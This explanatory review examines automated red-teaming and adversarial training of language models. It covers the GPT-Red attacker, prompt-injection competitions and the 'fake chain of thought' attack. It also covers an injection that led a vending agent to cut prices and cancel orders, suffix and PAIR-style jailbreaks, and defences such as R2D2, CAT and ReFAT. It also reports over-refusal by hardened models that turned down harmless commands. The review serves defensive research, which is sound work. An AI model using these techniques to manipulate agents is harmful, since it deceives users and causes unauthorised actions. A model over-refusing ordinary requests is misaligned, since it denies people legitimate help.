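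In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that it would learn to find each one's weak point. To check this, they trained an early version against nine fixed defenders and tried the attacks it found for one defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work on the others. This would count as poor transfer for a suffix, but here it's a good sign because it means the attacker had learned to adapt to its target. GPT-Red's breadth comes less from its individual prompts than from its ability to find a new one when the target changes. AmpleGCG can't do this because it writes suffixes without seeing how the target responds.

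Robust defenders should be especially useful, because attacks that beat them often work on other models too. In a 2025 competition, people attacked 13 models with indirect prompt injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues later tried a sample of the successful attacks on every model (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. The sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, all failed on Opus. Ball and colleagues had found the same asymmetry for suffixes.

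### GPT-Red against human attackers

OpenAI then re-created this competition with GPT-Red as the attacker and GPT-5.1 as the target. None of the scenarios or goals had appeared in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-Red and the people worked under different conditions.

| | People in the competition | GPT-Red |
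|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in advance | The conversation so far and the exact action to trigger | The goal, the material to alter and usually the user's latest message |
| Attempts | About 272,000 by 464 people, across 13 models | A limited number of trial queries, with no figure stated |
| Feedback | The agent's response to each attempt, and a verdict on request | The target's response, verdicts from judge models and often token probabilities |
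| Hiding the attack from the user | A condition of success in 34 of 41 scenarios | Not mentioned |

The people made many attempts overall, but GPT-5.1 was added only in the second of two main waves and received the fewest attempts of any model.

Being able to test drafts explains part of the gap. Wallace and colleagues gave the same scenarios to GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query GPT-5.1 and revise. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 even when both made the same number of queries, which is much better evidence of what the training added than the 84% and 13%.

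The rule that attackers must hide the attack could also matter a lot. For the more robust models in the competition, only 24% to 46% of the attempts that triggered the harmful action also kept the agent from mentioning it in its final answer. If GPT-Red only had to trigger the action, people might have succeeded two to four times as often under that same rule.

It's also unclear what the 13% is a percentage of. In the original competition, no more than 8.5% of the attempts on any model succeeded, so 13% can't be the share of attempts that worked on GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues describe taking the competition's data set of human attacks, removing each attack and having a model write a replacement. That data set contains successful attacks on all 13 models. If the 13% is the share of those attacks that worked on GPT-5.1, then people had developed most of them on other models, and the human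 figure is a transfer rate.

GPT-Red is probably better than most people at this task, but the ratio of 84 to 13 isn't a reliable measure of how much better. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. People can also write broadly effective attacks without training a model. In the competition, 63 nearly identical attacks, all based on the pretence that the environment was simulated, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

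### Tests on new models and systems

To test transfer, Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on versions of GPT that it had not trained against, including earlier models up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. GPT-5.1 was therefore probably also new to GPT-Red in the competition. But OpenAI built all of these models, presumably with much shared data and training, and GPT-Red started as one of them. Wallace and colleagues report no test on a named model from another company.

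The closest they come is an attack on Vendy, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise in. Its attacks then worked on the live agent. GPT-Red got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The test is realistic because GPT-Red had incomplete knowledge of the live system, but it covers only one system, which the simulation closely resembled.

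GPT-Red also tried to extract data from a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios absent from GPT-Red's training. The comparison was again an untrained GPT-5.5 with the same tools, and each attacker made three independent runs. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, GPT-Red is not very good at attacks that use images, or at attacks that require a back-and-forth with the target, which human attackers would manage with little trouble. Wallace and colleagues say that it has had less training on both of these and on jailbreaks. The defender models that Liu and colleagues trained had a similar gap, and in both cases the training had concentrated on other attack types. Reinforcement learning seems to extend an attacker's range mostly within the settings where it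 can earn rewards.

### Did GPT-Red invent a new kind of attack?

OpenAI says that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of prompt injection, the "fake chain of thought". Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In this attack, the injected text resembles that reasoning, and the target model processes it as its own.

A model trained on reward that invented an attack type nobody had shown it would have a kind of breadth that imitation can't provide. But it is disputed whether GPT-Red was the first to find its attack. MIT Technology Review later added a note to its article about a second research team, unconnected to OpenAI, that had developed a very similar attack at around the same time. The team called it "chain-of-thought forgery" and used it in a winning entry to a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version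 before the team first wrote about theirs, and updated its paper to acknowledge the other work.

The human competition makes the attack look even less unusual, because many people were using it by late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the participants' attempts into 27 strategies, and fake chains of thought had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of nearly 14,000 attempts.

None of this proves that OpenAI is wrong about the dates, which outsiders can't check. Who found the attack first also doesn't matter much for the question of breadth. Wallace and colleagues report that simple attempts to override instructions appeared early in training, and that fake chains of thought appeared only later, as the defenders improved. An attacker that progresses from crude attacks to one that skilled people also found has learned something useful.

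### Training defenders on the attacks

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models harder to attack. The best evidence that self-play helps is a controlled experiment on a smaller GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues trained it against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model instructed to write attacks, the same model able to test and revise its attacks, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. Training against the third produced the most robust defender and did so fastest.

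Wallace and colleagues measured robustness on six held-out collections of direct injections. Four came entirely from attackers they had trained, one came partly from such attackers, and one came from people. A defender trained against a learning attacker might do well on this mix because its training included similar attacks. They report only the average for this experiment, which doesn't show whether the advantage extends to attacks written by people.

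OpenAI has also included the attacks in the training of its commercial models. It used injections written by GPT-Red for GPT-5.6, and injections written by earlier versions of the attacker for previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-5.6's results vary widely between tests.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
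| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red in the re-created competition | Under 4% |
| Collected fake chain-of-thought attacks | About 4% (95% on GPT-5.1) |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% (over 90% on GPT-5) |
| Indirect injections held out of training | From 11% to almost 50% |

The last row contains the hardest tests and gives the best evidence of breadth. Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one data set from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks. Some of the failures may be scoring errors, which Wallace and colleagues say prevent any model from getting a perfect score on some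 tests. Even so, training on GPT-Red's weaker attacks evidently gave GPT-5.6 considerable but far from complete protection against stronger attacks and in new settings.

The perfect score against human attacks is less impressive because people wrote those attacks for models from 2025 and could not adjust them to GPT-5.6.

The comparison between generations can't show how much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many ways and OpenAI has not reported results for a version trained without the attacks. OpenAI says that neither general ability nor over-refusal got worse, but its announcement includes no figures.

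### Why 0.05% and 3.8% differ

OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* highlights a figure roughly 76 times as high, about 3.8% for "stronger" injections, from a chart in the same announcement.

The higher figure most likely refers to indirect injections. Wallace and colleagues report a success rate of just under 4% when GPT-Red attacks GPT-5.6 in the re-created competition, where all the attacks are indirect, and this is probably the same result. The competition's scenarios were also absent from training. The direct injections are closer to what GPT-5.6 was trained on, since they come from GPT-Red and involve the same kind of conflict between a developer's instructions and a user's message. An agent reading a web page has a harder job because it has to separate the content it needs for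 its task from the planted instruction.

The number of attempts does not explain the difference, because OpenAI averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts in both cases. But both figures are rates per attempt, so the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, a 3.8% success rate would give an attacker a 32% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and an 86% chance in 50. A 0.05% rate would give a 2.5% chance in 50 attempts and a 39% chance in 1,000.

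These are rough guides, because scenarios surely differ in difficulty. If nearly all the successes came from a few scenarios, more attempts would add little. We can't tell from the average alone whether this is the case, and the difference matters a lot to someone deploying an agent.

Both figures also come from an attacker that did not train against the finished GPT-5.6. In the competition test, GPT-Red could query the model and revise its drafts, which made the test harder than a fixed list of attacks. But a version trained further against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that this one missed. Several published defences failed once researchers developed attacks specifically for them. However, Wallace and colleagues note that their test leaves out the filters and other safeguards around OpenAI's deployed models, so a real attacker should succeed less often.

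### What outsiders can't check

Nearly all the evidence about GPT-Red comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in its models looking safe. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private to prevent misuse. This is a good reason, but it means no one else can repeat the tests, try GPT-Red on other companies' models or see which attacks it misses. Independent researchers could still check GPT-5.6's defences by testing it with their own attacks.

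The evidence is also mostly about prompt injection and may have little bearing on jailbreaks. An injected instruction, such as one to send a file to a given address, is often harmless in itself. The agent has to notice that it comes from a web page and not from its user. In a jailbreak, the user asks for something the model shouldn't give anyone, so knowing who is asking doesn't help. A model could become very good at ignoring injected instructions and still write a phishing email when its user presents the request as part of a story. OpenAI did train GPT-Red on some jailbreaks, but the robustness figures for GPT-5.6 all concern injections. OpenAI's safety documentation for the model reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, but that figure doesn't show how well the model resists them.

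### New goals and new targets in two open studies

Two smaller studies from 2026 used open models and report more of their results. Padmakumar and colleagues at Nvidia tested whether an attacker model works on goals it wasn't trained on. They trained Qwen3-8B to write attacks for a range of adversarial goals, with a language model as the judge. They took the goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities, and held some back for testing. The table shows the average success rate against two open targets, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B.

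| Attacker | Goals used in training | Unseen goals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without attack training | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Version that did best in validation | 85% | 29.4% |
| Best version trained only against Qwen3-8B | – | 37.8% |

Training raised the success rate by 51 percentage points on familiar goals but by only 8 to 17 on new ones. The true difference may be smaller or larger, because a language model with written criteria scored the familiar goals, while garak's pattern-matching detectors scored the new ones. For some new goals, the success rate was zero with and without training because the method for preparing the attacker's instructions had changed the goal into something the detector didn't check for.

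The model also seems to have specialised in the goals it trained on. Its success on some unseen goals peaked partway through training and then fell, while its success on the goals it trained on kept rising. Padmakumar and colleagues found that successful attacks were, on average, slightly less varied after training. A reward for variety helped in some runs but made others collapse.

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker trained against one model works against another. They left the language model that writes the attacks unchanged and trained a small network to choose its instructions. For each attempt, the network picks one of about 50,000 harmful requests and one of about 13,000 jailbreak tactics, then learns from whether the resulting attack succeeds. They trained it on one target model for 10,000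 attempts, then used it on another for 5,000 attempts without retraining. They tested two versions of the network, one that explored widely and one that concentrated on what had worked. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Choice of request and tactic | On Mistral-7B | On Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.2 | 8.8 |
| Exploring network, from the other model | 31.2 | 18.4 |
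| Exploring network, trained on this target | 36.3 | 15.5 |
| Concentrating network, from the other model | 55.5 | 25.4 |
| Concentrating network, trained on this target | 56.7 | 45.0 |

Training on one model clearly helped the network on the other. The concentrating network lost almost nothing when it moved from Llama to Mistral, but its success rate on Llama was much lower when it had trained on Mistral than when it had trained on Llama. Transfer was again easier from the harder model to the easier one.

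The comparison favors the networks moved to a new target, because they had finished training before the count began. The figures for networks trained and tested on the same target include early attempts, made before they had learned much. This may be why the exploring network appears to do better on Llama after training on Mistral than after training on Llama.

A more basic problem is that the network chooses the request as well as the tactic. It can raise its success rate by picking requests that models tend to answer anyway, and this strategy would transfer easily. Zymet and colleagues found that the concentrating network narrowed its choice of requests as it learned, while its choice of tactics stayed almost as varied as random selection. Much of the transfer in the table could therefore come from picking easy requests, which is of little use to an attacker who wants a particular request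 answered.

They also ran a test that avoids this problem, giving the network 400 fixed requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and letting it choose only the tactic. With up to 150 attempts per request, it succeeded on every request against Mistral-7B and on 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. In each case it had trained against the model it was tested on. But in the earlier test, random choices succeeded in 8.8% of attempts on Llama. At that rate, 150 independent attempts would succeed on nearly every request, so the high score may come more from the number of attempts than from anything the network learned. A run with random tactics and the same 150 attempts would show whether it does, but Zymet and colleagues compare their result only with other attack methods.

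## Training models to refuse adversarial suffixes

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, but most published work on adversarial training began with suffix searches on small open models. Researchers hoped that a model trained to refuse prompts with some suffixes would also refuse prompts with longer suffixes, prompts with suffixes found by other search methods, and jailbreaks that use no suffix. The evidence is much better for longer suffixes than for jailbreaks without a suffix.

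### A search inside each training step

Adversarial training comes from image recognition. In the textbook version, the developer starts each step by searching for the small change to an input that most raises the model's loss, a number that grows as the correct answer becomes less probable. The developer then updates the model to lower that loss. For a harmful request, the correct answer is a refusal, so the developer would search for the suffix that makes a refusal least likely.

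Most adversarial training methods for language models search for the suffix that makes a particular harmful answer most likely, whereas the textbook version searches for the suffix that makes a refusal least likely. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues point out this difference in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) and leave the textbook version for later work. The two searches can give different results because a suffix that makes the model write gibberish also makes a refusal unlikely, without producing a harmful answer.

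In the form used by Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, training adjusts the model's weights to minimise

α · average of [−log p(y | x + s*)] + (1 − α) · average of [−log p(v | u)],

where s* is the suffix s that maximises p(h | x + s).

In the first term, x is a harmful request, h is a harmful answer to it and y is a refusal. p(y | x + s) is the probability that the model outputs y when given the request and the suffix s. In the second term, u is a harmless prompt and v is a good answer to it. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much safety counts relative to usefulness.

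Suppose α is 0.5 and the search finds a suffix under which the model refuses a request for a phishing email with a probability of only 10%, a loss of 2.3. An update that raises this probability to 20% lowers the loss to 1.6. If the same update makes the model more likely to refuse any request, the probability of a good answer to a question about baking might fall from 50% to 25%. The loss on that answer would then rise from 0.7 to 1.4, which cancels the improvement. Training therefore favors an update that makes the phishing refusal more likely without changing the baking answer. The search then starts again on the updated model, which may have a different weakness.

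The second term only discourages the model from refusing harmless prompts like those in its data. If those prompts are all long conversations, the model can learn to refuse harmless short commands without a penalty from this term.

### R2D2

Training on adversarial suffixes is slow mainly because it needs thousands of them, and finding a single one with GCG took about 20 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters on one of the GPUs common in 2024. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) reduced this search with a method called R2D2, which they presented in the paper that introduced the HarmBench requests. R2D2 keeps a pool of suffixes throughout training. At each step it takes a few from the pool, improves them slightly against the current model and trains the model to refuse requests that contain them. It also trains the model to make the harmful answer less likely, and regularly replaces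 part of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

Researchers applied R2D2, a form of adversarial training, to the base version of Mistral 7B. Simpler forms had previously failed on language models. When GCG was run directly on the trained model, it succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been one of the hardest open models to attack.

The protection extended to other attacks, but unevenly. Every attack tested succeeded less often against the R2D2 model than against Zephyr 7B, which was built from the same base without R2D2. The improvement was smaller against three methods in which a language model writes the attacks, including PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the target's answers. Xhonneux and colleagues later measured this gap on 40 HarmBench requests. R2D2 cut GCG's success rate from 75% on Zephyr to zero. The rate for AutoDAN,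 which evolves readable jailbreak prompts, fell from 60% to zero. PAIR's fell only from 88% to 40% or 60% (the text and the chart give different figures).

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that R2D2 preserved general performance, because it scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. Zephyr is the closer comparison, and it scored 7.3 to R2D2's 5.7 in tests by Xhonneux and colleagues.

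Over-refusal was a bigger problem. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests as short commands, the grammatical form of most HarmBench requests, and the R2D2 model refused 23 of them. It would not tell a story when commanded to but told one when asked politely, and its refusals of harmful requests depended on phrasing in the same way. The model had partly learned to refuse a sentence pattern, so its refusals generalized poorly across requests. A test set written in the same style as the training set can't reveal this.

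### Hardening models with AdvPrompter

Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) replaced the search with AdvPrompter, an attack generator that writes a readable suffix in a second or two. They used it to write 2,000 adversarial prompts for each of two target models, then fine-tuned the models to refuse them. The table shows the percentage of validation requests on which AdvPrompter jailbroke each model.

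| Target | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Six attempts, before | Six attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 43.3 | 0.9 | 81.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.7 | 0.0 | 93.3 | 1.9 |

These rates come from checking responses against a list of refusal phrases, and the training taught the targets to write such phrases. A model that apologises and then helps anyway would count as safe. Paulus and colleagues give an example of this mistake in their other tests.

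This procedure trains the target on a fixed set of 2,000 prompts, whereas R2D2 searches for new attacks during training. The target therefore only has to resist attacks that worked on an earlier version of it. When Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter further against the hardened targets, its success rate recovered to roughly a third of its rate against the original models. For Vicuna that would be about 14% per attempt, and six independent attempts at that rate would succeed on about 60% of requests. Paulus and colleagues suggest alternating between training the attacker and the target, which is close to what OpenAI later did with GPT-Red.

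The hardening experiment included no other type of attack, so at most it shows that the protection extends across different requests. The targets lost only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This is good evidence that they kept their knowledge, but little evidence about whether they refuse harmless requests too often. Xhonneux and colleagues note that researchers normally run MMLU without chat formatting, and a model may refuse far more often with it.

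### Short suffixes in training, long ones in attacks

Attackers can use longer suffixes than the defender trained on, and longer suffixes tend to work better. Fu and colleagues found that, under certain assumptions, training on suffixes about the square root of M long is enough to defend against suffixes of length M.

The proof concerns a much simpler system than a chat model. It is a transformer with one layer and no non-linear parts, which reads N worked examples of a linear relationship and predicts the next value. The attacker appends M more examples and may shift each by a limited amount. The shifted examples stand in for the tokens of a suffix, and a large prediction error stands in for a harmful answer. After adversarial training with M_train shifted examples, the average error under an attack with M_test of them is at most

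O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴),

where d is how many numbers describe each example and O(·) hides constant factors. Only the last term depends on the lengths.

With an attack length of 100 and a training length of 10, the fraction in that term is 100²/10⁴ = 1. Increasing the attack length to 400 raises the fraction to 16, and increasing the training length to 20 brings it back to 1. The defender therefore only has to double the training length when the attacker quadruples the attack length.

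This result concerns scaling. Because the constants are unknown, it doesn't mean that training on ten-token suffixes protects a real model against hundred-token ones. Keeping the fraction at 1 stops the last term from growing with the suffix, but the term still contains N², so it may be large.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. Both lengths can be at most proportional to N, so that the suffix doesn't swamp the original prompt. The permitted shift must grow with the square root of d, and the examples must follow a normal distribution. The model must also start from a particular set of small weights and train indefinitely. The training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, which is easier to analyse than the loss itself.

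Fu and colleagues tested the prediction on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG attacks succeeded more often as the ratio √M_test / M_train rose, with correlations above 0.7 on all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes cut attack success by at least 30% in every setting, even against 120-token suffixes.

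These results are good evidence that the training also protects against longer suffixes, but weaker evidence for the square root. Attack success would probably correlate with any ratio that rises with the attack length and falls with the training length, so a high correlation can't establish the exponent.

Training on shorter suffixes also saves less compute than one might expect from the theorem. Training Vicuna took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50 tokens, so a tenfold increase in length only doubled the time.

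Four other suffix methods served as held-out attacks, although they are of the same broad type as GCG. The success rates of AmpleGCG and a method that writes readable suffixes (confusingly also called AutoDAN) fell to nearly zero in most cases. For the other two, BEAST and GCQ, the predicted relationship with length held on only some of the models. AmpleGCG was trained on suffixes that worked on undefended models, so its failure is weaker evidence for the defense than GCG's.

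Fu and colleagues also tried two jailbreaks that don't use suffixes on two of the models. The table shows the percentage of requests for which these jailbreaks worked after training on suffixes of each length.

| Attack and model | No training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna 7B | 84 | 53 | 42 | 55 |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5 7B | 71 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| DeepInception, Vicuna 7B | 76 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
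| DeepInception, Qwen2.5 7B | 89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The protection extended to other types of attack, since neither DeepInception nor PAIR resembles a GCG suffix. DeepInception, which hides the request in layers of fiction, stopped working completely. PAIR became less effective but remained a threat, and longer training suffixes did not help against it. One likely reason is that DeepInception uses the same fictional frame every time, so a model that refuses it once will usually refuse it again, whereas PAIR can generate a different prompt.

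The training made all five models less useful. In a comparison judged by Llama 3 70B, their answers did worse than before the training, but still about as well as those of an older OpenAI model, or better.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker who can only type is limited to the embeddings of real tokens, but a developer training the model can change the numbers directly, as in continuous adversarial training.

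The objective stays almost the same. If e(x) stands for the embeddings of the request, the search no longer looks for a suffix but for a set of small changes δ that maximises

p(h | e(x) + δ), with the change to each token no larger than ε.

The altered embeddings usually match no real word. But they are numbers that can be adjusted by small amounts, so the model's gradient shows which way to move each one to make the harmful answer more likely, and ten small steps are enough. GCG has to try hundreds of word substitutions for each improvement because it can't change a word gradually.

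Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that one R2D2 attack requires about 128 times as much computation as one embedding attack, and that R2D2's full training requires 299 times as much as theirs. The training times support a ratio of that order. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. At the speed Xhonneux and colleagues report for their main method, CAT, the full training run would take about 42 minutes on one GPU, so R2D2 uses roughly 185 times as much GPU time.

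CAT trains the model to refuse under these perturbations and makes the harmful answer less likely. It also uses ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness. The table shows results, in percent, for five models before and after CAT. Each column covers 40 requests, so one request changes a result by 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless commands answered |
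|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75 → 0 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 or less | 100 → 97.5 |

The training used no jailbreak prompts, so every attack in the table was held out. The large drops in GCG and AutoDAN successes are therefore clear evidence that the protection extends to attacks not used in training. PAIR was again the exception, as its successes did not fall on Phi-3-mini and fell only from 36 to 31 on Mistral.

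A second version, CAPO, did much better against PAIR. It uses preference optimisation, rewarding the model for favouring the refusal over the harmful answer more strongly than the original model did, and needs no data on harmless conversations. After CAPO, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests to Mistral and none to Zephyr. But Mistral then answered only 64% of the harmless commands and Zephyr 72.5%, so some of the extra protection may come from refusing more readily in general. This can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini also resisted every attack after CAPO and still answered 90% of the harmless commands, many more than after CAT.

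Fine-tuning Gemma without the perturbations did not make it more robust, so the gain there came from the attacks in training. Larger perturbations (higher values of ε) made Gemma more robust but less useful. At the highest values, the models resisted attacks well but were useless for anything else.

### The 2026 theory and a revised method

It isn't obvious why resistance to changes that no attacker can type should help against real words. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer the first theoretical explanation, using a one-layer model like the one in the short-suffix proof with an embedding table added. They show that the average error when an attacker alters the inputs is at most

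O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1).

M is again the number of altered examples out of N, and ρ is how far the attacker may shift each one. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding table, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The developer controls ε, the size of the perturbations in training. Raising ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound, so training on altered embeddings protects against altered inputs.

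In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, a very large ε drives every prediction towards zero if the embedding table stays fixed. No attack can change the output of such a model, but its output no longer depends on the prompt, like that of a chat model that refuses everything.

The bound is lower when no singular value is very large or very small, so Fu and Wang modify CAT by adding a penalty for spread among the singular values. They call the result ER-CAT. They tested both methods on six models. Each cell in the table gives percentages for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order. Success is averaged over five answers to each prompt. Usefulness is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

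| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 85, 13, 16 | 64, 8, 16 | 77, 37, 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 75, 7, 8 | 56, 12, 16 | 91, 16, 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41, 24, 16 | 24, 13, 5 | 87, 68, 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11, 3, 2 | 42, 5, 4 | 86, 46, 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71, 21, 17 | 46, 15, 14 | 91, 77, 74 |
| Gemma 2B | 42, 18, 16 | 21, 4, 4 | 64, 42, 40 |

ER-CAT had mixed results across models, although Fu and Wang conclude that it gives a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Llama 2 became clearly more robust with almost no loss of usefulness. Vicuna and Mistral became much more useful than after CAT but somewhat easier to attack. Llama 3.1 lost a third of the usefulness it had after CAT for little gain in robustness.

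The comparison also changes two things at once, because ER-CAT adds a new penalty and gives the adversarial part of the objective a fifth of the weight it had in CAT. The lower weight alone would tend to make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral, but it would not explain the improvement on Llama 2. When Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty on two models, neither robustness nor usefulness changed consistently, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributes. ER-CAT took 8 to 18 minutes per model, only about two minutes longer than CAT.

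Both methods appear far more effective against PAIR here than CAT did in 2024, and a loss of usefulness may partly explain this. CAT reduced Mistral's usefulness from 91% to 16%, and a model that answers badly in general also gives worse answers to harmful requests.

### How much of the breadth comes from the attacks

If a model resists PAIR better after training on suffixes, the suffixes may not be the reason. All these methods also show the model many harmful requests followed by refusals, which could help on its own. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects by including ordinary refusal training on plain harmful requests as a control. The table gives the paper's results for Mistral 7B, in percent. The last column uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

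| Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5 | 77.4 | 69.7 | 72.9 | 92.4 |
| Refusals of plain requests | 57.5 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 15.3 | 88.4 |
| R2D2 | 22.7 | 27.4 | 39.5 | 19.2 | 80.0 |
| CAT | 19.9 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 10.1 | 83.6 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 28.5 | 21.8 | 6.5 | 88.4 |

Plain refusals barely helped against GCG, while training on attacks made a large difference. Against PAIR, training on attacks added little beyond what plain refusals achieved. R2D2 lowered PAIR's success rate by 30 points, but plain refusals alone lowered it by 26, and CAT did slightly worse than plain refusals. Human-written jailbreaks show the same pattern. On Mistral, most of the protection against PAIR and human-written jailbreaks that seems to come from training on suffixes would have appeared without them.

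The result was different for Llama 3 8B, where training on plain refusals left PAIR's success rate at about 29%, while R2D2 lowered it to 19% and CAT to 16%. Without a jailbreak, Mistral complied with 41% of harmful requests and Llama with 10%, so Mistral had much more to learn from plain refusals. Training on attacks can therefore help against other attack types, but testing it on a poorly safeguarded model will exaggerate the benefit.

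Yu and colleagues' own method, ReFAT, relies on a shift shared by different jailbreaks, like the one that Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found. On three models, undoing the shift along the refusal direction stopped nearly all the GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and human-written prompts that had succeeded. ReFAT therefore repeatedly removes the refusal direction from the model's activations while the model learns to refuse harmful requests, instead of searching for adversarial prompts. The model then has to recognise harm by other signs.

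ReFAT was the only method in the comparison that clearly beat plain refusals against PAIR on Mistral. It lowered PAIR's success rate to 11.5% on Llama 3 and from 38% to 9% on Gemma 7B. Yu and colleagues calculate that it needs about 1,700 times less computation than R2D2. It appears to cause little over-refusal, but its training data included 150 other requests from the same collection as the harmless test requests, which probably makes over-refusal look lower than it is.

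Some GCG suffixes still worked. Yu and colleagues noticed that these often made the model switch to another language or to unusual slang, very different from the English instructions they had used to compute the refusal direction. They suggest computing the direction from more varied text.

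## Training on many attack strategies to resist new ones

Training on suffixes alone can leave a model open to persuasion and role-play. One remedy is to train it on as many kinds of jailbreak as possible, in the hope that any new attack will resemble something it has already learned to refuse. How well this works depends on how much new jailbreaks have in common with old ones and whether the model learns to respond to those shared features.

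### Tactics from real conversations

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), an early large-scale attempt, drew on logs of real conversations in which people had tried to jailbreak chatbots on their own initiative. The researchers used GPT-4 to list the tactics in these logs, then grouped them into about 5,700 distinct ones. Language models then rewrote harmful requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each.

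The result was WildJailbreak, the collection that Liu and colleagues later used to test self-play. It has 262,000 prompts, each with an answer for a model to imitate. About half are harmful requests, plain or disguised, paired with refusals. The rest are harmless prompts, many of which imitate the style of a jailbreak, paired with helpful answers.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions plus different parts of the collection. The table gives the results in percent. The outside jailbreaks are human-written prompts from a separate collection.

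| Safety data added | Outside jailbreaks that succeeded | WildJailbreak test attacks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks only | 44.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| All of these | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

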